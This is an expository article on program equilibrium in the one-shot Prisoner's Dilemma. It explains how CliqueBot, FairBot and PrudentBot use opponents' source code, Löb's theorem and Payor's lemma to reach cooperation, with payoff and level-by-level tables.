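# CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot: how reading another agent's source code makes cooperation possible, and what is lost without it

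## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better individually by defecting. Each program receives its opponent's source code before it moves. CooperateBot ignores the code and always cooperates. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it doesn't cooperate with programs that cooperate with everyone. Game theorists and decision theorists use such programs to study what players gain from seeing how their opponent decides, and what they lose when they can see only part of that process or when only one player can see the other's.

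The game itself is simple. Two players, Row and Column, choose once and at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row one point more in both cases, so Row doesn't need to predict what Column will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. Column's position is the same, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Howard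 notes that this stays true when the players may randomise.

This argument assumes that Column's action stays the same while Row compares its two options. Repeated play relaxes that assumption because a player can respond to a defection in the next round, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is uncertain. For a single round, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, so each should compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Howard found this argument strange and didn't want to have to settle questions about free will and backwards causation to assess it. He replaced the people with computer programs and gave each program the other's text, so that a program could check whether the two players were alike.

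### Choosing a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as its input, and each program returns Cooperate or Defect. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, then player 1's action is p₁(p₂) and player 2's action is p₂(p₁), and these actions determine the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, defines the game this way, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that don't change the reasoning here. The rules also have to cover programs that run forever. Oesterheld allows for a default action in that case, such as defection. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoided the problem by using a programming language without loops, so that every program stops.

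A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. This is a Nash equilibrium with programs in place of actions. Suppose player 1 replaces p₁ with some other program q. Player 1's action may change from p₁(p₂) to q(p₂). Player 2's action may also change, from p₂(p₁) to p₂(q), even though player 2's program is the same, because p₂ now has a different input. As Rubinstein (1998) puts it in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the response is to "the entire description of the opponent" and not to the opponent's action. Player 1 therefore can't hold player 2's action fixed while comparing options, so the dominance argument fails for programs.

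Three programs are enough to show this. Their current names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return Cooperate

DefectBot(opponent):
    return Defect

CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source code of CliqueBot:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot are the two old actions in the form of programs. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of its own source code. Row's payoffs, for each pairing of the three, are as follows:

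| Row's program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. This is an equilibrium because CliqueBot's action depends only on whether the other program's text matches its own. If Row submits any other program, the texts differ and Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The same holds for Column.

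Two CooperateBots also earn 2 each, but Row can switch to DefectBot and earn 3, since CooperateBot cooperates with every program. Access to the other's source code therefore makes mutual cooperation stable only if each program's cooperation depends on what it reads.

Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, because no program gets more than 1 against DefectBot. The program game therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in every column of the table, but it is not a dominant choice. Against a program that cooperates only with the exact text of DefectBot, DefectBot earns 3 and CliqueBot earns 1.

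Howard worked through one such population, with five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot (which he called MIRROR), each playing every other program once. A DefectBot scores 1 against each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

CliqueBot does this without risk. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, which means it never gets 0 in the table. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates, while CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates even with DefectBot. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

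### How a program can refer to its own source code

CliqueBot's pseudocode compares the opponent's text with its own, but its input contains only the opponent's. The programmer can't paste the program's full text into the program because, as Rubinstein points out, the full program always has more symbols than any text inside it.

The rules of the game can remove the difficulty. In Tennenholtz's version the computer holds both files, and a program may simply test whether P1 = P2. But a program can also manage without help, and Howard showed how with an algorithm in plain English. The algorithm consists of some instructions, followed by a copy of those same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions call for two checks on the opponent's text:

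1. Its first part must match the words in the quotation marks.
2. The remainder must be those same words again, this time in quotation marks.

Only the algorithm itself passes both. The program uses one quoted passage twice, first as a record of the instructions and then as a record of the quotation, so it never has to store more than about half of itself.

Howard's appendix does the same thing in 37 numbered lines of BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, and the last line is END. The program goes through its data twice. On the first pass it compares each item with a line from the first half of the opponent's listing. On the second pass it puts the word DATA in front of each item and compares the result with a line from the second half. At the first mismatch it prints "Different Program" and stops.

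A quine is a program that can reproduce its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this kind of self-reference is possible for computable functions in general, and the diagonal lemma guarantees the same for formulas of arithmetic, which matters for FairBot. Oesterheld notes that the results about program games are the same whether programs get direct access to their own code or have to reconstruct it.

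### Where the idea came from

Preston McAfee of the University of Western Ontario first described the self-recognising program in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. The game theorist Ken Binmore independently suggested modelling players as Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that exchange their Gödel numbers before they play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a complete text, so exchanging them amounts to exchanging source code. Binmore published his treatment in 1987, but he did not conclude that this exchange makes cooperation possible. Barasz and colleagues point out that he dismissed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

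Howard took up Binmore's idea in 1988 and learned of McAfee's result only when his own paper was about to go to print. Ten years later Rubinstein placed the construction in a general setting, where players choose machines for any two-player game. Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004 and traced it to John von Neumann, who in the 1940s had described a computer program as both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot depends on programs being both. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. That seems fair for published work, though McAfee's result is earlier.

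Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result, a folk theorem like those for repeated games. Any payoffs that the players can reach with some choice of actions, including random ones, can result from a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the others could force on it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that floor is 1, since a defector always gets at least 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than this, but so do much less equal outcomes. Suppose Row cooperates with probability 3/4 and defects otherwise, while Column always cooperates. Row expects ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25, and Column expects ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5. To make this an equilibrium, both players submit the same program, which defects if the other program's text differs from its own and otherwise plays the strategy assigned to Row or Column. Column earns less than Row, but any other program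 would earn it at most 1. The same method works for more players and other games, with a program that specifies a punishment for each player who might deviate.

The theorem therefore shows that programs that read each other can sustain fair cooperation, lopsided cooperation or mutual defection, but not which of these to expect.

### What the setting assumes

All of this requires that each player runs the code it shows. Howard compares CliqueBot with the "green-beard effect" in biology, where a single gene would give its carriers a visible label and make them help others with the label. A mutant that has the label but doesn't help can exploit the rest. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because the text it checks is the text that decides the opponent's action. If players could show one program and run another, a player could display CliqueBot, run DefectBot and collect 3. *Program Equilibrium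 in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a second version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, identifies the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of the setup.

The players also can't change their programs after submitting them. Once Column's CliqueBot has read Row's CliqueBot and returned Cooperate, Row would gain a point by overruling its own program and defecting, because defection still scores higher against a fixed action. The equilibrium survives because Row can't do this, and in this respect a program works as a commitment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lists commitments among the things that program games can model, along with AI agents and institutions that are transparent to each other.

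Finally, the reader has to be able to work out what the code does. No program can do this for every opponent. Rubinstein describes a machine that no opponent can predict. It runs the opponent's program on the machine's own source code and returns something different from the result. If that result was a prediction of the machine's action, the prediction is wrong. If the opponent's program never produces an output, neither does the machine. So this assumption can hold only for some pairs of programs, and how many depends on the reader's method.

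CliqueBot does not need this last assumption, because it only compares two strings of characters and never has to work out what the opponent's program would do. This makes it fast and easy to analyse, but it also means that CliqueBot cooperates with few opponents.

### One comment is enough to end cooperation

Suppose Row and Column both choose CliqueBot, but Column's programmer adds a comment, a line for human readers that the computer skips. The texts no longer match, so both programs return Defect and the players get 1 each instead of 2. Howard noticed the same problem with his own listing. Adding spaces to one line and adjusting the corresponding data produces a new type of program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original.

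A change of programming language has the same effect. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his in the language of recursion theory, a branch of mathematical logic. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the two original solutions would therefore have defected against each other. Cooper and colleagues call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle" for this sort of reason. Because CliqueBot is unexploitable, a mismatch leaves neither player with 0, and each gets one point less than from mutual cooperation.

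A programmer could try to patch CliqueBot with a list of acceptable texts. Howard noted that one can even write two programs that each recognise the other but not themselves. LaVictoire and colleagues object that, to write such a list, the programmers on both sides would still have to anticipate each other. Howard also suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could cooperate even if they differed in everything else. He offered this partly in reply to the worry that two copies of one program are really a single player and so face no dilemma. The subroutines must still match exactly, though, so a stray space in one of them can prevent cooperation.

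A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Rubinstein considered the obvious rule, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", and found it inadequate. It isn't an algorithm, and when both players follow it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent with it. Running the opponent's program to see what it returns doesn't help if the opponent does the same, because neither program would ever finish. FairBot replaces "plays C" with "provably plays C", so it can search for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

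## How FairBot reaches cooperation by proof

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. A player could submit a program that runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
SimBot(opponent):
    return the result of running opponent
           on the source code of SimBot
```

SimBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot, which both defect against it. When SimBot meets SimBot, Row's program runs Column's program, which runs Row's program again, and so on without end. Each run has to wait for the run inside it to finish, and there is no innermost run, so neither program ever returns a move. If the rules count a program that never stops as a defector, both players get 1.

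Rewriting one of the programs in another style or language does not stop the regress, which comes from what the programs do. A program can stop it by sometimes cooperating at random without running its opponent. FairBot avoids it by never running its opponent.

A proof can settle what a program returns without executing it. Imagine a program that counts to a trillion trillion and then cooperates. Running it would take millions of years, but anyone who reads the code can see that the counting ends and that the last line returns Cooperate. FairBot looks for an argument of this kind:

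```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that
       opponent(FairBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

FairBot refers to its own source code by the same technique as CliqueBot. When Row and Column both run FairBot, both programs cooperate, even though each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other's. This circularity resembles SimBot's problem, and it might seem to make both proof searches fail, which would lead both programs to defect. The searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955.

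### Provability and the box

"Proof" here means a proof in a formal system. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms and rules for statements about whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can check such a list mechanically, so it can go through all possible lists in order of length and test each one.

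PA can express statements about programs because every program has a Gödel number, which turns "this program returns Cooperate on that input" into a statement about whole numbers. Proofs are texts too, so they also have numbers. "There is a proof of X in PA" is therefore another statement of arithmetic, and PA can prove things about it. Logicians write this statement as □X and read it as "provably X". With an arrow for "if … then", FairBot's rule for an opponent whose cooperation is the statement Q is simply

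FairBot cooperates ↔ □Q

where the double arrow means that the two sides are both true or both false.

Three facts about the box do all the work below:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves X, then PA also proves □X. Given a proof of X, PA can check it.
- **Distribution:** if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. Joining a proof of "if X then Y" to a proof of X gives a proof of Y.
- **Repetition:** if □X, then □□X. This is necessitation again, but as a statement that PA itself can prove.

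If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then □X implies X for every X. But PA can prove this implication only for some X, and Löb's theorem identifies which ones.

A program that searched every possible proof would never finish if none existed. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give their programs an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable. A program without an oracle needs a limit on proof length, and the theorems below have versions for such programs.

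### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem says that, for any statement T, if PA proves □T → T (that T is true if it is provable), then PA proves T.

Although □T → T looks harmless, Löb's theorem makes it hard to prove, so the theorem isn't a way to prove arbitrary statements. For example, let T be the falsehood 0 = 1. Then □T → T amounts to the claim that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

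Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives a short proof of the theorem. Suppose that PA proves □T → T. The proof needs a helper statement S that refers to itself, and the diagonal lemma supplies one:

S ↔ □(S → T)

So S is true exactly when PA can prove that S implies T. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose S is true. By the definition of S, □(S → T).
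2. S is itself a claim that something is provable, so by repetition it is provable if it is true. Hence □S.
3. Distribution combines □(S → T) with □S and gives □T.
4. PA proves □T → T by assumption, so T follows.
5. The reasoning so far started from S and ended at T, and every step of it is available in PA. PA therefore proves S → T.
6. By necessitation PA proves □(S → T), which is equivalent to S. So PA proves S.
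7. From S and S → T, PA proves T.

The trick is in steps 5 and 6. S requires a proof that S leads to T, and the argument that S would lead to T is itself that proof.

### Two FairBots

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P is provable, FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so it cooperates. PA proves this implication, written □P → P, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

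P is a Henkin sentence, a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is provable. Leon Henkin asked whether such sentences are provable, and Martin Löb proved his theorem to answer the question.

This version is short partly because the two programs are the same, so one statement covers both. Barasz and colleagues call that "a tidy logical accident" and give a second derivation without it. Suppose Row writes FairBot₁ and Column writes FairBot₂, perhaps in different languages. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. PA can then prove each of these lines:

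1. □B → A and □A → B. These are the two programs' rules.
2. If □A and □B, then A and B. This puts the two rules together.
3. If □(A and B), then □A and □B. A proof that both statements hold contains a proof of each.
4. If □(A and B), then A and B. This follows from the two lines before it.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

The argument doesn't depend on how the two programs look. However many comments Column's programmer adds, PA will still prove □A → B, though the proof may be a little longer.

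Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. He had described a version of the program with a limit on proof length in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, under the name cousin_it. Barasz and colleagues took the proof from his unpublished draft, with his permission.

### Why the FairBots don't both defect

FairBot's definition seems to allow mutual defection as readily as mutual cooperation. It makes P true if P is provable and false if it isn't, so both programs cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. Löb's theorem rules out the second case, but this leaves open why no matching argument rules out the first.

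FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A proof that Row's program cooperates can be extended in a few lines to a proof that Column's does, and vice versa. In his LessWrong post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire points out that proofs of defection don't support each other in this way. A proof in PA that a FairBot defects would have to show that PA has no proof of its opponent's cooperation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

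Reversing FairBot's rule leads to mutual defection by the same kind of proof. Suppose a program called ReverseBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Let R be the statement that ReverseBot defects against ReverseBot. PA proves □R → R, so by Löb's theorem it also proves R. Two ReverseBots therefore defect and earn 1 each, even though they cooperate by default. The outcome depends on which action the programmer has made conditional on a proof. In a comment on Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), one reader calls the property □x → x "harmful fatalism" when x is a bad outcome, because an agent with that property brings x about merely by expecting it.

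### Calculating outcomes level by level

Finding a new derivation for every pair of programs would be slow. For programs like FairBot there is a mechanical method that needs no derivations. It splits the question "what does each program do?" into a series of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and uses two rules:

- "Provably X" holds at level n if X holds at every level below n.
- The real play is the action that a program takes at all high enough levels.

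When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at level 0. There are no levels below it, so "provably X" holds there for any X, including "the opponent cooperates." At level 1, the only lower level is level 0, where both cooperated, so each one's cooperation is provable and both cooperate again. The same happens at every later level, because both have cooperated at all the levels below it. They therefore cooperate in the real play.

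When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot defects at every level because its action doesn't depend on proofs. At level 0 FairBot cooperates, because everything counts as provable there, even the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. From level 1 onwards, FairBot cooperates only if DefectBot cooperated at every earlier level. DefectBot defected at level 0, so FairBot defects at all these levels, and in the real play both defect.

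| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| **ReverseBot** | ReverseBot | D | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because that level describes what would happen if PA were inconsistent and proved everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. At level 1, PA is consistent, but the stronger system that adds the axiom "PA is consistent" is not. Each further level adds one more step of consistency. If PA is sound, all of these systems are consistent, so only the high levels show what the agents actually do.

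PA proves a statement about these programs exactly when the statement holds at every level. It therefore proves that two FairBots cooperate. Although FairBot defects against DefectBot in the real play, PA doesn't prove this, because it is false at level 0. Proving it requires the extra axiom that PA is consistent, which will matter for PrudentBot.

The method is a simple case of Kripke semantics, a standard tool for logics with a box. It works for modal agents, whose actions depend only on what can be proved about their opponent's actions against them and against certain simpler programs. It doesn't work for CliqueBot, whose action depends on the opponent's text. The method gives exactly one outcome for any two modal agents, because the actions at each level depend only on the levels below. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" has no such order, which is why Rubinstein found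 two outcomes equally consistent with it. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a program that calculates the outcomes for reasonably simple modal agents.

The levels can also separate programs that look almost the same. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) asks whether FairBot is the only program that cooperates with itself, is unexploitable, and considers only its opponent's action against it. A reply to the post gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if □□Q, meaning that it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. Two copies of this program cooperate at every level, as FairBots do, but against DefectBot it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2. In real play it defects against DefectBot, as FairBot does, but proving this takes a stronger assumption of consistency. According to the same reply, FairBot is the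 only such program if the rule may not put one box inside another.

### Safety, and what it depends on

FairBot cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never gets 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. Row could earn more than 2 only by defecting while Column cooperates, but Column's FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

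Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound, but the condition matters because consistency alone would not be enough. Suppose Row's FairBot searches for proofs in a system made of PA and the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, because PA can't refute the axiom. Column submits a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. Row's system proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that Column's program cooperates, so Row's FairBot cooperates. But PA doesn't actually prove 0 = 1, so Column's program defects and Row gets 0.

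Odd as that FairBot is, ordinary FairBots can cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots don't need the same proof system, or even compatible ones. It is enough that the two systems have a common core, such as PA, with three properties:

- Löb's theorem applies to the core.
- Each player's system proves everything that the core proves.
- The core can prove the facts about the two programs that the derivation uses.

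This is enough because the derivation still works when □ means "provable in the core". If the core proves B, then so does Row's system, and Row's FairBot cooperates. So □B → A still holds, and □A → B holds for the same reason. The rest of the derivation can then be done inside the core. Barasz and colleagues give the example of two FairBots, one using PA with the axiom that PA is consistent and the other using PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but the programs cooperate because the proof needs neither axiom.

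This is a large improvement over CliqueBot. If Howard and McAfee had written FairBots, their programs would have cooperated without any prior agreement on language or logic. Both players still have to make cooperation, rather than defection, the action that needs a proof.

### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem gives the right answer, but many people find the method unsatisfying. The theorem's proof needs the helper statement S, which has nothing to do with the game, and FairBot never compares cooperating with defecting in its reasoning. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Andrew Critch, 2023) proves cooperation another way, using a lemma by James Payor. By Critch's count, the argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

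Payor's lemma is as follows: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The nested boxes are hard to read, and Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) offers an interpretation. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that if the group can verify that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. Critch calls this trustworthiness. The lemma's premise is that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy, and the conclusion is that it cooperates. The proof has six steps:

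| Step | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| x → (□x → x) | True whatever x is | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| □x → □(□x → x) | Necessitation and distribution | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| □(□x → x) → x | The premise | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| □x → x | From the two steps above | The group is trustworthy. |
| □(□x → x) | Necessitation | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
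| x | From the premise | The group cooperates. |

The statement about the group's cooperation already has the self-reference that S had to supply in the proof of Löb's theorem, so this proof has no helper statement. It also never uses repetition.

Critch applies the lemma to three agents, who may use different proof systems. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate. Together the three rules satisfy the lemma's premise, so all three agents cooperate. Three agents with a rule closer to FairBot's would also cooperate, but Critch notes that the proof is then more nested, with the first agent reasoning about the second agent's reasoning about the third.

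For two players, Payor's own version is simpler. Let A mean that Alice cooperates and B that Bob does. FairBot's rule for Alice is A ↔ □B. Payor's rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B)

Alice cooperates if she can prove that Bob would cooperate given a proof of her own cooperation. Payor first tried the more obvious condition A → B, "if I cooperate, so does Bob". But Bob responds only to cooperation that he can prove, so Alice would have to rule out cooperating for reasons he couldn't verify. Replacing A with □A, "it is provable that I cooperate", removes this problem and brings the rule closer to how a person might think about the choice. Alice treats her decision as settling what Bob can prove about her, so she doesn't have to follow an endless chain of reasoning about reasoning.

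A reader of Critch's post worried that a rule of this kind could make Alice cooperate with a defector. "If X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so if Alice could prove that no proof of her cooperation exists, she could prove □A → B whatever Bob did, and she would cooperate. But she can never prove this, because it would amount to proving that her own system is consistent, which a consistent system can't do.

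So what does Payor's agent do differently from FairBot? In its actions, nothing. The discussion under Critch's post contains the argument, which takes two steps:

- Suppose Alice cooperates under Payor's rule, so that □(□A → B). Her cooperation is itself a claim of provability, so repetition gives □A, and then □□A. By distribution, □B. FairBot would cooperate too.
- Suppose □B, so that FairBot cooperates. If B is provable then so is "if □A then B", and Alice cooperates under Payor's rule.

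The two rules therefore lead to the same action against every opponent. People have been slow to notice this. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) presented Payor's rule as a more promising kind of FairBot, partly because the proof that it cooperates with itself goes only two levels deep, while the author's earlier proof for the original FairBot went four. Four months later, the same author published a follow-up titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. After writing down his constructions, Payor also remarked that their core mechanism echoes Löb's theorem more than he had thought.

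Payor's lemma might still matter for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski argues that Löb's theorem has no good counterpart for such agents. In PA, if there is a proof that "if x is provable, then x is true", there is also a proof of x. But a person can be confident that her estimate of x is accurate while thinking that x is very unlikely. Demski also objects that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile, since a small difference in the strength of the agents' proof systems can decide whether they cooperate, even if both systems are almost certainly sound. Payor's lemma seems to him a better starting point for agents that reason under uncertainty, but he did not yet have a decision procedure for them. For agents that use proofs, the lemma gives a shorter explanation of FairBot's behaviour but does not produce any new behaviour.

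### FairBot against CooperateBot

CooperateBot cooperates whatever it reads, and PA proves this in a few lines, so FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. In the level method, both programs cooperate at every level, as two FairBots do.

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot. It could have earned 3 by defecting, as DefectBot and CliqueBot do, because CooperateBot cooperates even with programs that defect. But FairBot's rule requires only a proof that the opponent cooperates, and doesn't test whether that cooperation depends on FairBot's own.

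## PrudentBot and the case for defecting against CooperateBot

The obvious repair is to make the program check that its opponent's cooperation depends on its own. Suppose it cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates if and only if it does. With P for its own cooperation and Q for the opponent's, the rule is

P ↔ □(P ↔ Q)

Against CooperateBot, Q is certainly true, so "P if and only if Q" is equivalent to P, and the rule becomes P ↔ □P. This is again a Henkin sentence, so PA proves P by Löb's theorem, and the program still cooperates with CooperateBot. A reader proposed this rule in a comment on LaVictoire's LessWrong post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues. Another reader showed that it acts the same as FairBot against every opponent.

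The repair fails because "if and only if" in logic only compares truth values, so two true statements are equivalent even if they are unrelated. The programmer wanted to know what the opponent would do if the program defected, but there is no agreed way to express that question in logic when the program provably cooperates. PrudentBot instead checks what the opponent does against a program that always defects, which is a related question with a definite answer.

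### PrudentBot's two tests

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that
          opponent(PrudentBot) = Cooperate
       and PA+1 proves that
          opponent(DefectBot) = Defect:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot uses FairBot's cooperation test and adds the DefectBot test, which CooperateBot fails because it cooperates with DefectBot.

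Finding PrudentBot took some luck. LaVictoire had earlier described a program called Masquerade, which exploited CooperateBot, but Masquerade and the original FairBot defected against each other. He reports that the group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software for calculating outcomes.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and the added DefectBot test preserves this because it can only turn cooperation into defection. If the test gives the wrong result, PrudentBot may lose a cooperative partner or cooperate with an agent it could have exploited, but it never gets 0.

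The DefectBot test needs the stronger system because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can, because it adds the axiom this proof requires. The same is true of PrudentBot's own defection against DefectBot. PrudentBot needs partners that defect when they find no proof of cooperation, and a DefectBot test in plain PA would reject them, though it would still pass CliqueBot, which defects after comparing two texts.

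### Working out PrudentBot's play

To apply the level method from the previous section to PrudentBot, we need one extra rule. PA+1 excludes level 0, the case in which PA is inconsistent, so "PA+1 proves X" holds at level n if X holds at every level from 1 to n − 1.

CooperateBot always cooperates, so it always passes the cooperation test. It also passes the DefectBot test at levels 0 and 1, because there are no levels between 1 and n − 1 to check. From level 2 onward, the test includes level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails. PrudentBot therefore defects in the real play and earns 3.

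FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 onward. PA+1 excludes level 0, so FairBot passes the DefectBot test at every level. PrudentBot's rule against FairBot therefore reduces to the cooperation test, "cooperate if PA proves that FairBot cooperates". This is also FairBot's rule, so both cooperate at every level, as two FairBots do.

How PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself depends on how it plays against DefectBot. DefectBot passes PrudentBot's cooperation test at level 0, where everything counts as provable, and fails it from level 1 on. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 on, as FairBot does. It passes its copy's DefectBot test for the same reason as FairBot, and the two copies cooperate at every level.

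A variant called PABot runs both tests in PA. Against DefectBot, it also plays C at level 0 and D afterwards. But when PABot meets a copy of itself, its DefectBot test includes level 0, where the copy cooperates with DefectBot. The test therefore fails from level 1 onwards, so the two copies defect against each other and earn 1 each.

| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
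|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot** | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| **PABot** | PABot | C | D | D | D |

PABot loses FairBot as a partner too, since FairBot has the same C at level 0 against DefectBot.

One extra axiom is enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with itself and with FairBot, but it would need more to cooperate with some other opponents. For example, *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if it is provable that its opponent's cooperation is provable. This program defects against DefectBot only from level 2 up. PA+1 rules out level 0 but not level 1, so it can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program, even though the program would have cooperated back.

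Using a stronger system for the DefectBot test solves this problem. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. Barasz and colleagues point out that using PA+n with a much larger n for this test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe.

The choice of systems also matters when two PrudentBots meet. Suppose Row's uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+1 for the DefectBot test, while Column's uses PA+1 and PA+2. Column's program defects against DefectBot because PA+1 contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that Column's program does so requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove, so Row's program defects against Column's. FairBots don't have this problem, as they cooperate even when their systems contradict each other. In the discussion under the announcement by Barasz and colleagues,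 LaVictoire preferred PA for the cooperation test and PA+N, with some large N, for the DefectBot test. With N = 100, such a program cooperates with both the standard PrudentBot and one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

### How the five programs score

Here are Row's payoffs for every pairing of the programs so far:

| Row's program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
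|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

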